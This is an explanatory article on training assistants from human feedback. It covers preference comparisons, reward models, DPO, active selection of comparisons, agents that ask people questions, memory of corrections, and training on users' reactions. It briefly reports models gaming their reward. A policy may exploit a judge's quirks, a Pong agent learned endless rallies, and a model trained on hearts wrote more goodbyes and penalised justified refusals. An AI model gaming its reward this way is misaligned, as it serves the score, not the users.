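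These pairs are not independent. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. A ranking of nine answers can carry at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new answers. They solved this by processing each prompt's pairs as a group.

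The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%. The models were about as good at predicting a rater's choice as a fellow rater would be. Both groups liked the final models. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

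### Training the policy on the learned reward

Once it has a reward model, the developer can train the policy without asking people about every answer. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. The reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those that people compared, however, and the policy may find strange answers that it scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

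score = reward − λ × log(π(answer) ÷ π_start(answer))

π(answer) is the answer's probability under the current policy, π_start(answer) is its probability under the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β for λ, but that β is unrelated to how reliable people are.) If training raises an answer's probability from 1% to 4%, the logarithm is 1.39, and with λ = 0.02 the penalty is about 0.03 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

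The best possible policy for this score has a simple form, which Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, set out:

π(answer) is proportional to π_start(answer) × exp(reward ÷ λ)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point. With λ = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of their combined probability. With λ = 0.5 it gives 88%, and with λ = 0.1 it makes the better answer about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A weak penalty can therefore make the assistant almost always choose an answer that raters only modestly prefer.

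### Direct preference optimisation

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues saw that developers could use this formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the policy:

reward = λ × log(π(answer) ÷ π_start(answer)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they introduced in 2023, puts the remaining expression into the loss:

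L = −log [1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ × (g_chosen − g_rejected)))]

where g is log(π(answer) ÷ π_start(answer)). The developer can now train the policy directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. If training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the difference in g is 1.39. With λ = 0.1, the policy in effect predicts the rater's choice with a probability of 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart.

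DPO is simpler because it replaces two rounds of training with one. But it doesn't by itself provide new comparisons, and the answers in an old dataset may differ greatly from those the policy produces after training.

### Why a fixed set of comparisons goes stale

Suppose the tenant's assistant starts out rambling, and raters compare 10,000 pairs of its answers. Most of their choices will favor the less rambling answer. After some training, all its answers are concise, and raters might now have to choose between one that explains how to claim the deposit back and one that only gives the deadline. The old comparisons provide little information about which of these they would prefer, and another 10,000 from the same rambling model would add little more.

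A policy can also learn the wrong behavior if its reward model is not updated as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent learns. InstructGPT was only partly trained this way, since most of its comparisons were between answers from models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

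At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways to collect choices:

| Method | Which model writes the answers | When training happens | Which two answers the rater compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the choices are in | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Two random answers |
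| Online | The current model | A small update after every 64 choices | Two at random out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current model | A small update after every 64 choices | The two out of 16 whose predicted choice is most uncertain |

Shorter periods work better, but each new period requires retraining the reward model and the policy from scratch. Online collection avoids this by continuing from the existing weights, but raters must be available throughout training, and training has to wait for their answers.

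### Choosing the most informative pair

Asghari and colleagues started from a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters, which had already learned from demonstrations. Their information-directed method repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, 100 versions of the reward model predict the probability that a rater would prefer the first.
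3. The software selects the pair for which these 100 predictions vary most.
4. The rater chooses between the two answers.
5. The software updates the reward model and then the policy.

The 100 versions of the reward model share one large network, because training 100 complete models would take far too much computation. They differ only in their heads, small networks that turn the large network's output into a score. Together with one more head that supplies the reward for training the policy, these heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each of the 100 heads is the sum of a fixed random network and a network that learns from the choices. The random networks make the heads' scores differ at first. Where there are many choices to learn from, the trained networks compensate for the random ones and the scores converge, but where there are few, the scores continue to differ.

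The method can therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty that look the same in a single prediction. If all 100 heads predict that people will choose A 50% of the time, the variance is zero and another choice would add little information. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. At least one group is badly wrong, and the rater's choice will help show which.

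One example prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The comment said that about 20% of the water we take in comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers. The heads varied least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They varied most on "positive" and "Neutral.", where a choice shows which reading of the comment people prefer. The heads had not yet learned from any choices, so this shows only that they respond to differences in meaning.

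The policy update uses the predicted probability P that a rater would prefer an answer to its rival. The basic training signal is P − ½, so if P is 0.8, the better answer gets +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. Training this way works at first, but then performance collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With an ε of 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. Returning to a version from before the collapse or training more slowly also helped, but gave worse results than the nudge.

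The nudge puts slightly more weight on raising the probability of text the policy has produced. The paper does not explain why this works. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a bad answer doesn't determine what replaces it, so the policy may drift towards text worse than either answer. A penalty also keeps each update close to a running average of the policy's recent weights, rather than to the original model, as in InstructGPT.

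Asghari and colleagues measured each policy by how often a rater would prefer its answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed policy did as well as the offline policy with 200,000. If a choice takes a minute, that saves 3,000 hours of work. The gain comes from several changes, and the selection of pairs explains only part of it, since online collection with random pairs also did much better than offline collection. Versions that updated the policy directly from choices, as DPO does, instead of using a reward model were not competitive.

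### Simulated raters and a long extrapolation

The choices in this experiment came from a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues argue that its preferences are complex enough to stand in for those of people because Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter model. But the simulator turned its scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learned reward model also assumed, so its errors were exactly the kind the method is designed to handle. It also didn't reproduce the fatigue or changing standards that can affect people's choices.

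The simulator also judged the final results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because the model can score well by exploiting quirks in how they judge. The same risk applies to a simulator. All four methods had the same judge, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but an efficient method may also learn the judge's quirks faster.

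Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the offline one, a 1,000-fold gain. They measured the tenfold gain, but they got the 1,000-fold figure by fitting a curve to their results and extending it. The experiment used 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so they had to extend the offline curve to 5,000 times as much data. They also assumed that the win rate would keep approaching 100%.

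Other laboratories cannot easily check either figure, because Asghari and colleagues used an internal collection of prompts and did not aim to give enough detail to reproduce the results. They say earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times, with a narrower range of prompts.

### What the theory guarantees

Choosing which questions to ask is called active learning, and statisticians have studied it for decades. A simple case is a reward that is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as its length. One choice then adds

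P(1 − P) × (difference in the feature)²

to the Fisher information about that feature's weight, which measures how precisely the data can determine it. The first part is 0.25 when both answers are equally popular, but only 0.05 when the reward gap is 3, because the choice is then nearly certain. This favours close pairs. But two almost identical answers differ in hardly any feature, so the second part is close to zero. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) accordingly recommends pairs with moderate differences in reward that also cover a wide range of answers. It adds that comparing answers to different prompts makes each label more useful.

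Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that uncertainty about a gap matters only while it leaves the winner in doubt. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 and another a gap of 0.2 ± 0.8. Many methods would ask about the first because its range is wider, but that range lies entirely above zero, so its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's simpler method asks about the pair with the largest value of

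margin of error − size of the estimated gap

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second.

One of their examples has d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except one with a small gap ε. A method that relies on width alone keeps asking about every pair until it has settled the hardest one, which takes a number of questions proportional to d/ε². Their method drops each pair once it is settled, so the number is proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 questions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

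They also have a more elaborate method that is guaranteed to find the preferred answer in every pair with whatever probability the developer specifies. The main term in the number of questions it needs is close to the lowest any method could achieve. The guarantee assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that no pair is exactly tied. The method must also ask people all the questions from its main stage again at the end, because the proof doesn't cover answers that influenced which questions came next.

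Other guarantees concern the policy as well as the reward. Optimism, a popular approach, favours answers that might be very good. Li and Yan showed that this can waste questions. In their example, one answer is better than two others, but an optimistic algorithm is unsure how much worse those two are. It therefore produces them more often, and the rater compares them with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the best answer. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty λ shrinks. If the largest possible reward is ten times λ, that is about 11,000 rounds.

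To fix this, they compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They proved that the total shortfall then grows more slowly than the number of questions, so the average shortfall tends towards zero. But the proof covers only a fixed list of possible answers with no prompts, a much simpler setting than a chatbot's.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) explores randomly instead. Its algorithm picks a random reward function near the current estimate, trains a policy for it, and asks people to compare that policy's behaviour with the previous policy's. The total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. A second version collects a batch of pairs and selects the most informative ones, so several raters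 can work in parallel. These guarantees also assume the Bradley-Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and they require a reinforcement learning program that can find a nearly optimal policy for any such reward.

### When random questions do as well

Selecting questions does not always help in practice. Christiano and colleagues used three reward predictors, an early and much smaller version of the 100 heads, and chose the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. In some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing clips at random. They called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation.

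*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained with an online version of DPO. The selection method first picked the prompts for which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the widest gap in the policy's implicit rewards. AI judges chose the preferred answer in each pair. Active selection brought no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round of questions and training took about 20 times as long.

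Active selection did have one advantage, which was that it better preserved general ability. With the smallest Gemma model and a judge specialised in safety, random selection lowered scores on general ability tests by an average of 9.6 points, because training collapsed in some runs, while active selection barely changed them. The benefit was much smaller with two of the other models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are varied enough for random pairs to be informative. The selection rule may also explain their result. Picking the widest gap favours pairs in which the policy already clearly prefers one answer, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend. Oh and colleagues tested only this one rule, so their result is weak evidence about methods that look for disagreement between reward heads.

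*Random Is Hard to Beat* also shows that a high win rate can hide a loss of general ability. When a weak reward model judged the comparisons, policies beat their starting point in over 90% of them but lost more than 10 points on general ability tests.

The choice of test matters in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) too, which used a large language model instead of human annotators. One method of selecting pairs, MaxMin, improved the average score on four tests by 0.111, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. MaxMin did better on truthfulness and general chat quality, but random pairs did slightly better on school mathematics and clearly better on following precise instructions.

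Zhao and Jun's results are more encouraging. They used Anthropic's public collection of human preferences, hid the recorded choices, and revealed each one when an algorithm selected that comparison. Averaged over 50 runs, their simpler method predicted unseen choices better than random selection and four other methods. But they trained only a small reward head on top of a frozen language model, and they leave open how much a better reward model improves the final assistant. They tested the method with the stronger guarantee only in a modified form and on artificial data.

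### Real people and hard questions

None of these experiments had live raters answer both selected and random questions about a language model. Christiano and colleagues had live raters, but compared selected with random questions using choices computed from the true reward. Zhao and Jun's choices came from people, but those people had never seen a question that an algorithm picked for them. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a reward model trained on human choices to label new answers, because asking people in every round would cost too much. It also argues that good human labels usually cost far more than the computation needed to select them. If so, a method that takes 20 times as long could still save money, provided it reduces the number of labels.

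Live raters might reduce the benefit, because the most useful pairs in theory may be the hardest to judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons but only about 65% on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy. Online collection also compares two answers from the same policy. If the researchers erred independently, these rates imply that an easy choice gives about 0.49 bits of information and a hard one about 0.23. Selecting hard pairs would therefore help only if a perfect answer to one were more than twice as useful as a perfect answer to an easy pair. Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons, but discussion takes time.

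Hard questions may also take longer to answer, so the number of choices doesn't fully measure effort. Christiano and colleagues found that the agent learned more per choice from longer clips, but less per frame, and they picked a length that made good use of the raters' time. A trial with real people would need to measure time as well as the number of choices, and have different people judge the final answers.

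Selecting pairs by disagreement has another weakness when raters share a misconception. If they consistently prefer the answer that gives the tenant 30 days instead of the correct 14, the reward heads will all learn to score that answer higher. Their predictions then hardly differ, so the software stops selecting comparisons about the deadline even though it has learned the wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews methods that select the rater along with the comparison, which could send the question to a housing lawyer. But the software would still need to detect that the deadline is worth asking about.

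## Acquiring facts by asking people questions

If the tenant's assistant can't look up how long her landlord has to return the deposit, it can ask someone. To learn this way, it has to notice that it doesn't know the fact, choose what to ask and whom, judge the answer, and store it where it can be found when needed.

### Deciding whether to ask

An agent can treat a gap in its knowledge as a set of possible answers with a probability for each. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) values a robot's question by how much it should reduce the uncertainty:

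value = H(before) − average of H(after), weighted by the probability of each answer

H is the entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for comparisons. If the tenant is equally likely to live in any of four states, H is 2 bits. Asking whether she lives in the first state removes 0.81 bits on average, asking whether she lives in one of the first two removes 1 bit, and asking which state she lives in removes both bits.

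But if all four states have the same deadline, those 2 bits are useless to her. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues therefore score a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's decision, minus the user's effort in answering. Say a correct deadline is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. An assistant that is 70% sure the deadline is 14 days can expect 7 points if it answers now and 10 if it first gets a reliable reply, so it should ask if her effort counts for less than 3 points. If it is 95% sure, her effort must count for less than 0.5 points. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds.

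*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) penalizes each question separately for interrupting the person, for the time they need to answer, and for every period the task has to wait. The interruption penalty applies even if the agent withdraws the question before anyone answers.

### Why the most informative question can fail

In ordinary active learning, the agent picks the question whose answer would teach it most. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, pointed out that this assumes a single teacher who is never wrong, always answers and costs the same for every question. In *Visual Curiosity* (2018), for example, an agent learned to recognise objects by questioning an "oracle" that supplied the answers. A paid rater comes fairly close to such a teacher, but a volunteer can ignore the question.

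The agent should then multiply the value of an answer by the chance of getting one. A question worth 10 units with a 5% reply rate yields 0.5 units on average, while one worth 3 units with a 40% reply rate yields 1.2. The first question would need a reply rate above 12% to be better. These values also change as the agent learns, because the 400th answer about the colour of a shirt adds much less than the first.

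Donmez and Carbonell proposed choosing the person and the question together, since the best question for a housing lawyer may be useless for a tenant. When questions differ in cost, the agent can divide each question's expected usefulness by its cost, a strategy that *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls return on investment. In *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, Zilberstein proposes that the agent also track how likely the answers it has collected are to be right, so it can weigh the cost of new answers against the value of correct ones.

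### An agent that questioned Instagram users

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, tested the trade-off on real volunteers. Their agent asked Instagram users about photographs they had posted, in order to train a vision model that answers questions about images. It worked in a cycle:

1. The software samples a newly posted public photograph, and the policy chooses a question about it.
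2. Paid crowd workers check that the question is not offensive. The agent then posts it as a comment, after a sentence introducing itself as a computer science research project.
3. A language program reads any reply and extracts the answer, if there is one.
4. The software marks the question as a success if it brought new information and as a failure if not. A classifier learns from these records to predict which questions people will answer.
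5. The vision model trains on the photographs, questions and answers collected so far.
6. The policy trains on the new rewards and begins asking different questions.

Nobody had to rate the questions, because a reply or its absence served as implicit feedback. The reward for a question was

reward = α × predicted chance of a useful reply + (1 − α) × uncertainty of the vision model

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the model had rarely seen a deer, its uncertainty would be high and a question about one would earn more. Once people had identified enough deer, the uncertainty would fall and the agent would move on.

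This is a weighted sum, so it can rank questions differently from the multiplication above. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hard question in the example has a value of 1.0 and the easy one 0.3. At α = 0.5, the hard question scores 0.53 and the easy one 0.35, even though the easy one has the higher expected yield. The easy question scores higher only if α is above two thirds. If a developer sets α too low, the result is close to ordinary active learning.

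A question's wording affects the answers people give, as does its subject. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022), the university's account of the work, gives the example of a photograph of a person with an unfamiliar animal. "What type of animal is that?" may get a sarcastic reply or none, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get "No, that's a deer."

Learning such wording one word at a time would take far more attempts than people would tolerate. Krishna and colleagues therefore first trained a network to represent realistic questions as points in a compact space. The policy then only chooses a point, which a fixed decoder turns into a question.

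### What the deployment found

The deployment lasted eight months and compared four agents:

| Agent | What earned it a reward | Useful replies at the end | Final accuracy of the vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Replies and uncertainty | 33% of questions, up from 22% | 39.4% |
| Active learning | Uncertainty only | 12.3% | 31.4% |
| Reply-seeking agent | Replies only | The highest rate of the four | No useful improvement |
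| Agent choosing freely among all words | Replies, uncertainty and good grammar | 6%, when the researchers stopped it | No useful improvement |

The full agent questioned 236,000 people and received about 70,000 answers. The active-learning agent asked nearly 275,000 questions but received about 30,000 answers, partly because it chose long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were designed for a left-handed person. The reply-seeking agent came to ask easy questions about colours and the time of day, so the vision model learned little else from the answers.

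Krishna and colleagues report that the full agent became 112% better at recognising new visual information. They measured accuracy on 50,104 questions about social media images that the model had not trained on, with answers from paid workers. The article gives a rise from 18.13% to 39.44%, which is an increase of about 118% rather than 112%. Accuracy roughly doubled, but the model still got about six in ten questions wrong. The other headline figure, a 25.6% advantage over active learning, is also a relative one. Accuracy was 39.44%, compared with 31.4% for active learning, a difference of 8 percentage points.

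For the same number of answers, the two agents' vision models were about equally accurate. The full agent therefore did better because it got more answers, and those answers were no less useful. Its reply rate was also close to the practical limit, since human editors who reworded its questions raised the rate only to 37%.

The agent's reply rate came at the expense of the range of its questions. Over time it asked more about materials, colours and whether something was in the picture, and less about how many things there were or why someone was doing something. A developer who needs those harder facts may have to pay people for them. Even the volunteers' answers were not entirely free, because the crowd workers had to vet every question before it went out.

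The classifier also rewarded replies that contained an answer, whether or not the answer was true. The risk is modest when people describe their own photographs but serious when they give legal advice. Krishna told Stanford HAI that researchers still had much work to do on the biases such an agent could pick up from people.

### Keeping corrections in a written memory

The 2022 agent asked about everyday objects, most of which current general-purpose models already recognise, and it had to retrain its vision model to keep what people told it. An agent deployed today is more likely to lack private knowledge, such as a bank's rules for offering credit cards. Developers can store what people teach it in a written memory without changing the model's weights.

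Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. They work for The Memory Company and used its memory system, Spark. A second language model played the customer, and a task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended in the correct state. The agent could always search about 700 policy documents. Each task came up four times, and the memory started empty.

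When a conversation ends, the agent learns whether it succeeded. In the version with corrections, it also receives the correct actions after a failure and a list of where its own actions differed. The agent must then write one rule in a fixed form, such as "WHEN a customer wants travel rewards but refuses an annual fee, THEN apply for card X." An agent that knows only that it failed may write only what to avoid, because it has no evidence of what would have worked.

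Before saving a rule based on a correction, the software checks that it contains the decisive details, such as the card's name or an amount. If any are missing, the software rejects the rule and lists the missing details so the agent can try again. The agent may give a reason for the rule only if something it looked up during the conversation supports that reason.

Each rule comes with a question that a future agent might ask, which helps the search find the rule. The agent starts each conversation with a reminder to search its memory before responding and to reread any relevant rule before an important action. Spark ranks the results by relevance and by how useful agents have found them. If memory conflicts with the policy documents, the policy documents take priority.

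A new rule must not contradict or weaken one the software has labelled as verified. If two similar situations call for different actions, the agent writes a single rule with a branch for each and marks it as replacing the old one. Spark also merges duplicate rules and removes outdated ones.

Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it received corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. The rules also helped a model that had not written them. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the memory Claude had built, and Claude reached 31.4% with Mistral's.

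These gains came from repeating the same tasks. When the agent first tried the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, but it succeeded about as often as it did without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on a different rule. The experiment therefore gives evidence that memory helps in recurring situations, but little evidence that it helps in new ones. Even on recurring tasks, after Mistral Large solved one with the help of corrections, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

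The feedback was also always correct, because it came from the benchmark's answer key. The software checks that a rule matches the correction, not that the correction is right. If a bank employee gave the wrong card as a correction, the rule would still pass, and later agents would have instructions not to contradict it. Each condition ran only once, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between runs.

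### When the agent has the rule and ignores it

Storing a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections that users had given to coding agents, such as to clean up temporary files, and tested six models on 19 new tasks where those corrections applied. Without the corrections, the models met 31.6% of the requirements. A memory system called Mem0 raised this to 42.5%, and putting all the corrections in the prompt raised it to 55.0%. The models did best, at 70.1%, when each correction came with the conditions for applying it and a check on the agent's work.

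TellOnce produces such rules automatically. It ignores instructions meant only for the current task and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear. Before TellOnce uses a check, a language model writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call then labels the examples without seeing the intended labels. TellOnce uses the check only if the two sets of labels agree and the check gives the right result on every example. In tests with simulated users, TellOnce reduced violations in all six combinations of model and benchmark. In the hardest combination, Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke 68.8% of the applicable preferences.

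A memory can also do harm if it is retrieved in the wrong case. *Decision Context* (2026) warns that a rule that doesn't fit can leave an agent worse off than having no memory, and that developers will miss this if they test only the cases the rule was written for. Tablan and colleagues checked for this harm and found that, of the 13 tasks Mistral Large could solve without memory, it solved 10 with corrections, a loss small enough to be chance.

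### Checking a fact before sharing it

A shared memory spreads mistakes to every user, so an agent should check a claim before storing it, for example by asking another person. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person who judges it is right 80% of the time. If two people independently confirm it, the probability that it is true is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With three it is 98%. But if the second and third are repeating what they read in the first person's post, the probability stays at 80%. The agent should therefore ask each person without showing them the earlier answers, and find out how they know. When people disagree, it also needs a way to estimate how reliable each of them is.

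Another check is to trace the claim to its source. *Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system that stores each user's message unaltered before a language model extracts facts from it. Software then compares the facts with the message and rejects those that add a date or an amount, or that share too little of its wording. In one audit, it rejected 11 of 132 facts. This would catch the error if an assistant noted "30 days" when the user wrote "14 days", but if the user was mistaken about the law, the assistant would have to find the statute to catch it.

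Memory systems can also record how well supported a fact is. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing the source, time, evidence, confidence and history of changes with every note. Veracium, the memory library released with *Ground Truth First* (2026), presents a fact as an unverified claim if its only support is something a third party wrote. It rates a summary of several sources as no more trustworthy than the weakest of them.

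The agent can also watch what happens when someone acts on the claim. A bank's database gives a clear result, but most outcomes are harder to interpret. If the landlord pays after the tenant cites the 14-day deadline, he may have intended to pay anyway. Seeing the same result repeatedly gives stronger evidence. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's rules for organising its memory. A rule becomes "Established" only after holding up over several rounds, and the system revises or removes it if the evidence contradicts it.

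A fact can also pass every check and later become false, such as when the legislature changes the deadline. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) proposes recording what each conclusion depends on, so that the agent rechecks the conclusion when one of those things changes. In the main test, this method was nearly as safe as checking everything every time and used 37% fewer checks. It works only if whoever writes the note also records what the conclusion depends on.

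### Where a correction applies

The tenant may be right that her landlord has 14 days, while a landlord in another state has 30. If 5% of users live where her rule applies, an assistant that gives it to everyone corrects the answer for them but may make it wrong for the other 95%. The note should therefore include the place and date. Rules also differ between firms, so one bank's rule for waiving a fee may violate another's policy.

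Some corrections combine a fact that others can use with a preference that they may not share. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding procedure that would help a whole company but uses one employee's way of naming variables. The paper's system, ShareMem, puts the procedure in a shared memory with a prompt to look up the user's naming preference. Each user's preference stays in their own memory, which other users' agents can't search.

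They tested ShareMem with four language models. In web navigation, sharing procedures raised the percentage of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points compared with using only the user's own history. It helped most when that history contained little relevant information. They also tried a version that showed the agent other users' preferences, labelled as hints. In personalised tasks such as ordering deliveries, its average success was lower than ShareMem's with all four models, although it scored better on a few measures of consistency. In a coding test, three of the four models did worse with this version than with only the user's own preferences and no shared procedures, though the difference was tiny for one of them.

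When an employee corrects the agent's work by renaming a variable, the agent still has to decide whether the change reflects her own taste or a company-wide rule. A single correction looks the same in both cases, so the agent can ask her if the answer is worth another interruption.

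## Learning from the ordinary use of a deployed system

Every question an agent asks interrupts someone. A company with a popular product can also train on what its users do anyway, such as accepting a suggestion, complaining about an answer or coming back the next day. This behavior also reflects the tasks people really have.

### The cycle

Companies that train on live use first record users' reactions. Software, often another model, then turns the reactions into rewards or picks out examples worth copying. The company trains on these, checks whether the new version has become unexpectedly worse at anything, releases it and starts again.

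Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

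0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. A model that maximises expected reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. For the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

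Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so data is plentiful, but like comparisons, it becomes outdated as the model changes. The training method needs on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the model. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

### Why reactions are hard to read

Tab gets a clear response to nearly every suggestion, but a chatbot doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot attached a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from a few kinds of conversation and from the users who like sending hearts.

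Written reactions are more common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.5% |
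| The same request again, with nothing added | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Attempts with feedback outnumbered praise by about 21 to 1. After the fifth message in a conversation, these attempts made up 83% of what users wrote. A lot of the feedback therefore comes from long conversations with people who were willing to keep trying, while people who gave up after one bad answer leave no explanation.

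A follow-up may also have nothing to do with quality. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting models to individual users, notes that a follow-up may move the task forward or reflect a change in the user's goal. If the tenant asks for a shorter letter to her landlord, the first one may have been too long, or she may want to keep it and send the short one as a text message. Some users also give false feedback on purpose. The paper assumes only that people's feedback makes the next answer better for them on average.

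### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested the link by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for several differences between users, including how many prompts each sent on the first day. Where the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share of messages with a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. An 8% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of staying to about 52%.

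This is weak support for hearts, because 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. It is also only a correlation. People who already like the chatbot may both send more hearts and be more likely to return.

Han and colleagues next trained a reward model to predict whether a message will get a heart. They used a million messages, each with up to ten turns of conversation before it. If P is the predicted probability of a heart, the loss is −log P for a message that got one and −log(1 − P) for a message that didn't. They raised the share of messages with hearts in this data to 10%, because at 0.1% a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. This inflates the predicted probabilities, but the model can still learn which replies are more likely to get hearts.

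Even excellent replies rarely get a heart, so a missing heart is weak evidence about any single reply. Averages were much more informative. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

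Han and colleagues therefore combined it with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from expert raters. They trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training favoured the one with the highest reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts:

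| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the baseline | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

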